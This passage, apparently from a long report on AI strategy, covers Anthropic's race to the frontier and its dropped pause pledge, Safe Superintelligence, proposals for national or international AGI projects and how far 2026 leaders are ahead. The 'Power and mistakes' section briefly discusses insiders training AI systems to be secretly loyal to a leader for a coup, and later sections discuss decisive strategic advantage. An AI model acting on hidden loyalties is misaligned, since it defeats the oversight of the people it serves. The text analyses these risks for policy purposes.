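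This is the clearest case of Anthropic giving up a possible lead for the reasons it gave when it started. The company is the only source for its motives, and nobody knows whether Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT. But a start-up that releases the first successful chatbot can expect a lot of money and attention, so Anthropic probably did make a real sacrifice. The delay was short, because OpenAI released its own chatbot some six to eight months later. OpenAI didn't know that Anthropic was holding back, and the false rumour about Anthropic may have hurried it.

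In April 2023, a month after *Core views*, the news site TechCrunch described a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned a model called "Claude-Next". It would be ten times more capable than the best AI at the time and cost about a billion dollars over 18 months. Training it would take on the order of 10^25 arithmetic operations, on tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic also told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards.

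That last claim resembles Bostrom's cyclists more than a race to the top. If it was right, a company just behind the leaders in 2026 would soon have no influence, so Anthropic had to be among the leaders. People raising a billion dollars naturally tell investors that the winners will be hard to dislodge, so the document may be a poor guide to what Anthropic's leaders believed. Still, it gave investors and anyone else who read it a reason to hurry.

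From then on Anthropic competed on capability. In 2023 Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, became popular with programmers. That October, Anthropic was early in offering a model that could operate a computer by itself, though the first version worked poorly. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models.

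Anthropic's published position was weaker than that. *Core views* said that the company did not wish to advance the rate of progress, generally kept its capabilities research private and tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities. A reader could reasonably have expected more restraint than followed, but the document did not promise that Anthropic would stay in second place. The leaders may have said more in private, and if so, people who invested or took jobs on that basis have a stronger complaint than the public does.

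Elon Musk said in September 2025 that Anthropic could never win, but by the summer of 2026 he was calling it "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq that November.

Anthropic has sometimes turned business away. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* notes that Anthropic's rivals accepted the terms it had rejected. Amodei says the company has given up revenue or a large part of its lead many times. But he concedes that a leading company pulls others upward more strongly and that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

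That concession exposes a gap in the founding argument. The argument gives a careful laboratory good reasons to be near the frontier and somewhat better reasons to be at it, but it doesn't specify when the laboratory should stop advancing. Each slightly better model improves the company's research and increases its influence, but the harm from accelerating everyone else is spread across the whole field and is much harder to see.

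### "Moderate accelerationists"

A harsher critique from within the AI safety community says the trouble began before Anthropic existed. It calls the founders "moderate accelerationists", people who had been speeding up AI since their years at OpenAI while giving safety as the reason.

The main charge against Anthropic's founders is that they built the models that started the boom and then published their methods. A January 2020 paper on "scaling laws" showed that a language model's performance improves predictably with more data, computing and parameters. Four of its ten authors, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. Brown was also first author of the paper that introduced GPT-3, and another founder, Benjamin Mann, was second author.

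Anthropic does not dispute any of this. It said in *Core views* that several members of its founding team had developed scaling laws in 2019 and that the team had led the effort to train GPT-3. The critique accepts that the founders did not do this work alone. Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling of the models, and Radford, who started the GPT series and was first author of the GPT-2 paper, did not join Anthropic.

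Publishing the scaling laws is the hardest part to defend. Before them, a company that spent ten times as much on a model was gambling on the result. With a scaling law, it could estimate the gain in advance, and so could any competitor that read the paper. People who wanted more time for safety research had little reason to give competitors that ability. Hao reports that GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and that researchers at Google and Meta asked for the means to build their own. Their executives mostly held back until ChatGPT came out.

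Defenders say somebody else would soon have built such models anyway. The critique replies that Google had invented the transformer, the design behind all the GPT models, and still would not pool its computers to train one giant model after seeing GPT-3. This is a good reply about whether a rival would have done it in 2020 or 2021, but it is less convincing over ten years, because the method worked and chips kept getting cheaper.

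The founders also had a safety reason for wanting better language models. Anthropic says they wanted systems that could read and write so that researchers could experiment with AI that engages with human values. Amodei told Hao much the same in 2019, so they did not invent this reason later. Their method of learning from human preferences became a standard safety technique, but it also made language models pleasant enough to sell. Anthropic accepts that the method has commercial value and still counts it as safety research because later techniques built on it. The founders should get both the credit for the safety technique and the blame for making language models easier to sell.

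Christiano, who worked with them at OpenAI and was later a trustee of Anthropic, has defended the early scaling on the grounds of "hardware overhang". If AI developers hold back while chips keep improving, somebody may eventually use all the accumulated hardware at once, and capability will jump. Developers who scale up earlier use the hardware gradually and give society more warning. Christiano guessed that this benefit was larger than everything the AI safety community would have achieved with the extra time from slower progress. The critique objects that the supply of chips isn't fixed. When OpenAI used more of them, Microsoft built more data centres and Nvidia increased production.

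Neither side has quantified this, and Christiano was judging work he had been part of. The overhang argument also fits GPT-3 rather badly, because it favours gradual growth and GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced the year before. The colleagues who wanted to scale up in smaller steps could have used the argument against Amodei.

"Moderate accelerationists" therefore fairly describes what the founders did at OpenAI, though not what they intended. The critique also includes a guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. The authorship of two papers is not enough to establish this much larger claim.

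Another complaint is about who can restrain the company now. Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no shares to protect and were meant to choose a majority of the board. The critique points out that they appointed Reed Hastings of Netflix and another technology executive, both of whom Anthropic praised for their experience in growing companies. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust some direct power over safety, including the right to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. This is more than Google ever gave DeepMind, but a review cannot block the company's decisions.

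### The pledge to pause

From 2023, outsiders had one fairly simple way to check whether Anthropic was more careful than its competitors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules, listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and the safeguards each would require. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

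Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 took effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem," since the total risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the responsible ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

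Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as Futurism reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast."

In a post accompanying the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition. It said it sometimes couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were available by the time the trials finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and no company could implement some of the security measures that future models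 would need on its own.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some situations involving "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
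| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic's founders feared that situation, and it is where a promise to pause would hurt the company most. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, as every company already is, and by July it had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

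Some people had relied on the old promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the researchers Williams and Freund, confirms that the earlier policy included a commitment to pause, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice. He still thought Anthropic had gone back on its word and made future agreements between laboratories and governments harder to trust. Holden Karnofsky, who had once overseen OpenAI's safety work from its board, argued for the new policy. He had not been at Anthropic when it made the specific commitments, and he considered them a mistake.

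His view has some merit. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure is worth little, and a conditional promise can help competitors slow down together if each can check what the others are doing. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The new reasoning also follows quite naturally from the founding argument. If the world is safer with a careful laboratory at the frontier, a pause that costs the laboratory its place there makes the world less safe. But any laboratory that believes it is more careful than the others can say this, and Anthropic's founders had stopped believing it of OpenAI. The pause pledge had given outsiders a way to tell a careful laboratory from one that only believed it was careful, without trusting anyone's character. The founding argument can still be made without the pledge, but it now depends much more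 on Anthropic's judgement of itself and its rivals.

That judgement matters most if AI turns out to be too dangerous to build. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. But if the evidence remains as ambiguous as it has been for biology, the company may never come to believe this, even if it is true. So far Anthropic has responded to such uncertainty by adding safeguards and continuing to build.

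In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down and called on the whole industry to do the same. By then, several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe laboratory. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pause, and he did not rule out a longer delay.

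Anthropic was therefore willing to pause without a rule that forced it to. Its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost it much. A company that its own competitors describe as the leader can manage a six-week delay, and the new policy already requires the most from Anthropic when it is ahead. The pause does not show whether Anthropic would wait in the harder case that the old pledge was written for, when a less careful rival is about to overtake it.

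## Safe Superintelligence and national-project proposals: plans for one project after 2023

By 2024 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all selling competing models, so no newcomer could hope to be the only serious project. Some people still made plans for a single project. Ilya Sutskever started a company whose only product would be a safe superintelligence, while others wanted governments to merge the existing laboratories or replace them with an international one. The strategists of the 2000s had planned for a field without established competitors, but anyone planning a single project now also had to decide what to do about the existing companies.

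### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and helped lead its work on aligning superintelligent AI. In November 2023 he and other board members dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within days because staff and investors supported him. Sutskever left the following May and a month later founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* quotes its website's promise of "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". SSI would not chase product releases or benchmark scores, an approach it called "scale in peace", according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

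The plan is close to Hassabis's old idea of a secluded research centre, and this time investors were generous. SSI raised $1 billion within four months and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, although it had no product or revenue. In July 2026 Nvidia invested $5 billion and promised access to its new Vera Rubin computing platform, according to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*. These sums add up to $8 billion, the total Singh cites from The Economist, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion.

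Investors may still lose patience. A longer Hebrew article, Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, says some of them are believed to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. It also suggests that Safe Superintelligence will probably spend Nvidia's money on Nvidia's chips.

In 2017 Sutskever told Musk that anyone building safe AGI needed the best results every year and an overwhelming hardware advantage. SSI has published no results, and with just over 50 employees it is tiny beside its competitors. But in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever predicted that research would again matter most. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thought that more data and computing power would still help but would not bring the same leaps again. SSI has little chance unless he is right, in which case a small company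 with a better idea could overtake much larger ones. Bostrom imagined something similar when he wrote that one missing insight might be holding the whole field back.

Safe Superintelligence stayed out of the market for AI products, but it relied on people who knew its ideas and had to compete with other companies to keep them. In 2025 Gross left for Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the company, and Sutskever replaced him as chief executive. Gross was an investor and entrepreneur rather than the main scientist, so his departure may not have hurt the research much.

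The founders originally planned to build superintelligence without releasing anything first. Sutskever told Patel that he had come to see more value in gradual release. He argued that people need to see very powerful AI because they find it hard to imagine, and that engineers have made complicated things such as aircraft safer partly by learning from failures in use. He also thought that superintelligence might take a long time. These are good reasons, but OpenAI has long given similar ones for releasing its own models. The more SSI releases, the more customers it will have to satisfy and the more its competitors will be able to study.

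In August 2026 Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said that the company's first model would appear that month. The model was rumoured to be able to update its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, while reading a document. Existing models lose what they read when the conversation ends. The experts whom Globes consulted were less sure that SSI had made AI safer. A model that keeps learning is harder to test before release because it can change afterwards. SSI seems not to have launched the model that month, and it entered the last part of 2026 with a great deal of money but nothing that outsiders could examine.

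SSI also had many imitators. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 independent research laboratories that AI scientists had founded in two years, with $23 billion between them. Several have aims that sound like SSI's. Each may see itself as the patient project that will get AI right, but there are still many of them.

### A Manhattan Project or a CERN

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He thought that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that automated researchers might then produce superintelligence within about a year. He expected the American government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle something of such military importance or protect it from Chinese spies. He also expected the leading laboratories to join more or less voluntarily. He argued that a large lead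 would make development safer, because a country two years ahead could spend some of that time on alignment, while one only two months ahead would have to keep going. Bostrom had made the same argument about the leading project in a race between laboratories.

That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the American Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also give the AI industry a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to fill certain defence orders before all others.

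Despite the proposal's name, the commission wanted public money for several competing companies rather than a single laboratory, which would probably have made the domestic race faster. Its definition of AGI was also confused, since it required a system to be at least as good as humans and also better than the sharpest human at every task. Critics complained that nothing in the nearly 800-page report showed that China was racing towards AGI. They compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. China's 2017 plan aimed for a trillion-yuan AI industry by 2030, which sounds like ordinary industrial policy, though an old public document is weak evidence of what a government intends now.

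The commission has since given more attention to restricting China. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal for a new agency to stop China from evading export controls. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

Hassabis and others prefer CERN as a model. In 2023 three researchers proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single secure laboratory that would develop advanced AI for all its member states while a worldwide moratorium stopped everyone else. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) objects that CERN and the Manhattan Project are poor models because people will use AGI mainly for commerce rather than for science or war. The moratorium would also have to stop companies that are developing advanced AI, whereas CERN's founders didn't have to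 close any profitable particle-accelerator companies.

### What a merger would gain

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most careful comparison of one project with several. It is a research note from Forethought, which studies how society might handle the arrival of very advanced AI, and it considers merging all AGI development in the United States and allied countries.

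The clearest benefit is that the merged laboratories would stop racing one another. They would no longer have to worry about less careful rivals at home, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge to pause. Merging would also reduce the number of attempts to build a dangerous system. In Arbital's card game, several laboratories each draw from the deck, and a single black ace drawn by any of them ends the game.

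A merger might also improve security. Thieves who steal a model's weights get the model without having to train it, and each separate laboratory gives them another set of computers to break into. A single project would have more money for defence and probably government protection. It would also be easier to oversee, because inspectors could concentrate on one organisation and a government that wanted a pause would have to give the order to only one management.

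Each of these benefits could be smaller than it looks. Forethought notes that teams within a project can race each other, and Google's two AI groups did so for nine years. A government could regulate several companies, or help them all secure their computers, without merging them. A very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had combined. Competition also does some good, because rivals examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

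### Power and mistakes

Forethought's main worry is how much power the project would have. A laboratory with competitors has to sell its best models to keep up, which gives everyone else access to powerful AI, whereas a monopoly can keep its best models for itself. It would also be much closer to the government than any of several companies could be, if only because the president has limited time to divide among them.

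Both problems make a coup easier. A small group inside the project might train AI systems to be secretly loyal to its leader, and no independent laboratory would have both the skill and the motive to find out. OpenAI's founders feared that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, and later that Musk might. Whoever ran a national project would face the same temptation and would be closer to the military.

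Supporters of a single project can design safeguards, such as requiring it to publish its risk assessments, stay out of political lobbying and let many companies sell access to its models. Forethought doubts that these rules would hold, because they would depend on policy rather than competition. A company that stops serving its customers loses them to a competitor, but a monopoly that has become powerful enough could drop a rule and keep operating.

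A single project would also have nobody outside it to correct its honest mistakes. If it chose a bad alignment method, there would be no second laboratory with a better one and no other experts who worked on equally capable systems. A lone project can take more time over its decisions, so it may make fewer mistakes, but each would matter more.

Forethought considers the overall effect of merging very unclear, but its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. That guess rests partly on a belief that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent. Someone who put the risk at 50 per cent might reasonably accept considerable political danger to reduce racing. But the most pessimistic people, such as MIRI's leaders, would see little benefit in a merger, because they would expect a national project that used current methods to end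 as badly as any other.

Some supporters of merging say it will happen anyway, so it is better to do it early and well. One argument is that training will become too expensive for more than one project. Forethought replies that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. This is a bit generous, since competition between two sellers usually lowers prices, leaving less revenue to split, but it still shows that high costs don't automatically lead to a monopoly. Another argument is that the leader will eventually gain a decisive strategic advantage and centralise everything itself. Forethought thinks regulators could prevent this, for example by making the leader sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

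### A merger at home and a race abroad

A merger in one country removes only the rivals in that country, so the merged project can still pause only for a limited time. Suppose, using invented figures, that the leading American laboratory is two months ahead of another American laboratory and eight months ahead of the best Chinese one. It can pause for about two months before the other American laboratory catches up. If the two American laboratories merge, they can pause for about eight months before the Chinese one catches up.

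They might gain more than that by pooling their chips, and Forethought points out that speeding up now could allow the United States to go more slowly later. But China could respond by merging its own laboratories, perhaps more efficiently, trying harder to steal the American weights, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy and a shortage of competing ideas might also slow the merged project. If these effects cut the lead from eight months to four, the Americans would still be better off than with a lead of two. A law that made both laboratories pause together would be better still, since it would keep the full eight months without giving China a new reason to hurry. However, Congress might not be able to pass or enforce such a law.

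Politicians who had created a project to beat China would also find it hard to explain why it should stop and wait, however long its lead.

An international project could include some of the foreign rivals. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes one modelled on Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban training runs above 10^27 operations unless the project approved them. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and each founding government would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

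The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone and to block any decision. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes. The other founders would have 15 per cent between them, so all the founders together would only just reach that threshold. Non-member countries would get a share of the profits and access to some of the models, as long as they didn't train large models without permission or attack the members. Those that broke the rules would lose all trade in AI.

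China could join, but only as a minor shareholder. Stalin objected to the Baruch plan because the other side could easily outvote him, and China could object to Washington's outright majority for the same reason. Forethought answers that China would do better with a guaranteed share than with nothing, which is probably true if China expects to lose the race. The proposal's author has since become more hesitant about it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment.

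### What the rivals would have to accept

All these plans depend on particular behaviour from competitors who have plans of their own.

| Plan | What happens to existing competitors | What its supporters have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| SSI | They carry on | None of them finds the crucial idea first, or copies it quickly |
| Aschenbrenner's national project | American laboratories join, and China's continue | The laboratories accept government control, and China cannot steal the results |
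| The commission's 2024 programme | American companies receive contracts, and China's continue | China stays behind after Congress has announced a race |
| One Western project | Western laboratories merge, and China's continue | China's reaction does not use up the extra lead |
| Intelsat for AGI | Companies become contractors or stop frontier training | China prefers a share of the profits to its own AGI |
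| Multinational AGI Consortium | Everyone outside stops | Every country that could build AGI enforces the ban |

SSI is the only one of these plans that could start without anyone's permission, but for the same reason it does nothing to slow its competitors. The government plans could slow them, but only by taking over companies that have grown far more expensive since Google bought DeepMind. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who would expect compensation. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would avoid paying it by seizing the AI companies and giving their owners "$20 and bus fare". He wants to take a dangerous technology away from a few very rich men and is little concerned with winning a race. A government that followed his plan would own several competing laboratories and would still have to decide whether to merge them.

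## The competitors of 2026 and how far the leader is ahead

Anyone who wanted a single AGI project at the end of 2026 would have had to overtake or absorb at least ten serious developers in the United States, Europe and China. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi news report, counts 44 models that year from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta alone.

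| Developer | Founded | Stated reason | Main backers | Leading model or series, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Build general AI safely and for everyone | Thiel, Musk and Tallinn, then Google | Gemini 4 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Keep AGI out of any one company's control | Musk and other donors, then Microsoft | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Do safety research on the most capable models | Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, then Amazon and public shareholders | Claude Fable 5.2 |
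| xAI | 2023 | Understand the universe | Musk, now through SpaceX | Grok 4.6 |
| Meta | 2013, relaunched 2025 | AI research, later "personal superintelligence" | Meta's own revenue | Muse |
| Mistral | 2023 | Open models and a European alternative | Venture capital firms and the chip-machine maker ASML | Mistral Large |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2023 | Models for its cloud customers | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max |
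| DeepSeek | 2023 | Basic research towards AGI | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund | DeepSeek V4 |
| Moonshot | 2023 | AGI | Alibaba and other Chinese investors | Kimi K3 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | Turn Tsinghua University's research into products | Chinese technology companies and state funds | GLM-5.3 |

Fears about AI did little to motivate the last six, which wanted better products, cloud customers, national independence or scientific achievement. Microsoft belongs with them, since it now trains its own models as well as backing OpenAI, although Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, runs its AI work. xAI is harder to place because Musk had been warning about AI for years before he started it. Someone who wanted all these companies to stand aside for one careful project could appeal to worries that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic shared, but that appeal would probably not persuade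 Alibaba.

### What the index measures

The most useful public measure of who is ahead is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress. The index combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one scale. Epoch AI found that models tend to reach the top of a single benchmark within one to three years, after which it stops being useful. The index gets round this by using models that have taken several tests to link those tests together. If enough models have taken both an old, easy test and a new, hard one, Epoch AI can estimate how much harder the new one is. It can then compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if the two have hardly any tests in common.

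By June 2026 the index drew on more than 50 benchmarks and covered 168 models. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and the original GPT-4 scores about 126. The units are arbitrary, and the scores are imprecise. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161, with a plausible range of 158 to 170, but had scored 159 in a slightly earlier edition. Some of the underlying results come from the developers themselves.

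### Weeks at the top, months further down

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until February 2024. Epoch AI calculated that the 17 models that led in turn from then to June 2026 held first place for a median of about seven weeks.

The time a single model spends in first place understates its company's lead, because companies often overtake their own models. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 held first place one after the other for a total of 194 days. The singleton forecast depends on how long a company stays ahead of other companies, and Epoch's data allow a rough estimate for early 2026. Anthropic was the first rival to match GPT-5.2 Pro, after 56 days, and GPT-5.4 Pro, after 84 days. It came within a third of a point of GPT-5.5 Pro after 47 days. OpenAI's lead over its rivals was therefore about seven to twelve weeks.

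The same data show how far behind each of the other developers is, measured from the date when a model first scored as high as that developer's best.

| Developer | Best model by mid-June 2026 | Score | Lag when it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155 | 2 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155 | 4 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153 | 6 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 153 | 7 months |
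| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 150 | 8 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 149 | 8 months |

A difference of a point or two can change these lags by months, and positions change quickly. The model Google released in February was six points behind by June. xAI was last in April, but in July the testing company Artificial Analysis rated xAI's next model, Grok 4.5, above every model except Anthropic's, according to the Washington Examiner.

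By autumn the leaders were closer still. In October Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that it matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index but was three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index, where Fable 5.2 had scored 65 and passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

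Prices are consistent with close competition. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $8 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to their top models and $40 per million tokens the models produce. Anthropic had charged $10 and $50 for the previous Fable. A company with no close competitor would have less reason to cut the price of a better product, although falling costs may explain some of the cut.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or about eight points, between January and May 2026. Its method favored the open models, because it counted one as having caught up if it was not significantly worse than the closed model. When Epoch required a higher score instead, the lag was six months. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them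 more heavily to public ones. Mantell and Stewart put them six to seven months behind on cybersecurity.

### Models that the public has not seen

A public index can't measure a model that its developer keeps private. A company may still be testing its best model, or may want it for its own research. Some models also reach only a few customers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it mainly to organisations it has verified. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers.

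In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist gave outsiders a rare look at an unreleased model (Pachocki, 2026). The paper reports the company's internal measurements of log-perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, read the values off OpenAI's chart as about 0.78 for September's GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for November's GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for the unreleased model. On those readings, the unreleased model improved on GPT-6.2 Astra by more than GPT-6.2 Astra had improved on GPT-6 Astra.

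This doesn't convert directly into a lead, because the measure covers only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Its models still became far more capable because of what OpenAI did in later stages. Most companies' scores also can't be compared, because the companies divide text up differently and test on different text.

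Microsoft's models can be compared with OpenAI's because OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test. Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. Microsoft was therefore at least four months behind on this measure, and further behind OpenAI's private model.

No comparable figure exists for Anthropic, which has unreleased models of its own. A rival planning its next move in November could not have known whether OpenAI was months ahead of everyone or Anthropic had something just as good.

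### Why nobody gets away

Robin Hanson expected competitors to stay close together because innovations spread between them, and many have. Google published the transformer and OpenAI published the scaling laws. Employees who change jobs can't lawfully take a model's weights, but they remember which expensive experiments failed. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Mistral's came from DeepMind and Meta.

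Finished products also reveal information to competitors. A developer can ask a competitor's model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this. Even without distillation, every competitor can learn from a successful release that an approach works and is worth paying for.

The leading American companies stay level partly because they mostly buy their chips from the same few suppliers. Bogaart and colleagues found that the computing capacity added each quarter was doubling about every nine months. About 72 per cent of global AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which probably explains much of the Chinese lag. Some chips still reach China despite export controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers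 moved $3 billion worth of chips there through Malaysia.

The leaders also have so much money that it is hard for any of them to outspend the rest for long, and very hard for a newcomer to join them. By late 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion on computing and OpenAI about $750 billion, by Parekh's count. Each was worth roughly $1.2 trillion. Google can pay for DeepMind out of its own profits, which Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* presents as its main advantage. xAI belongs to SpaceX, whose value passed $2 trillion when it listed its shares.

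Laboratories are becoming more secretive, as Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in his debate with Hanson. When the testing organisation METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Yet OpenAI caught up with Anthropic's newest model within days, so leaks can't fully explain how rivals keep up. Companies with similar talent, chips and money may reach similar results at about the same time.

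### How far ahead would be far enough?

At the present pace, a lead of two to six months is far too short to give a company a decisive strategic advantage. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original data. If task length stands in for capability, a company two months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival, and one six months ahead is less than three times as capable. For a two-month lead to give a 64-fold advantage, capability would have to double every ten days.

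Task length is a crude measure of capability, but a better measure would be unlikely to show that a factor of 1.4 is enough for world domination. Followers can also do a lot with slightly older technology. In a controlled test, Epoch had the open-weight model GLM 5.3 break into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A project trying to shut down its rivals would have to be safe from their retaliation.

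Even a short lead can become decisive if AI capability grows steeply enough. Under the illustrative assumptions Bostrom uses in his equation for an intelligence explosion, a project with a two-month lead is still only about 1.4 times as capable as its rival a year after the crossover, the point at which AI takes over most of its own improvement. But the ratio reaches 64 about a day before the equation gives an infinite value, though no real project would follow the curve that far.

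### A failed forecast or a postponed one?

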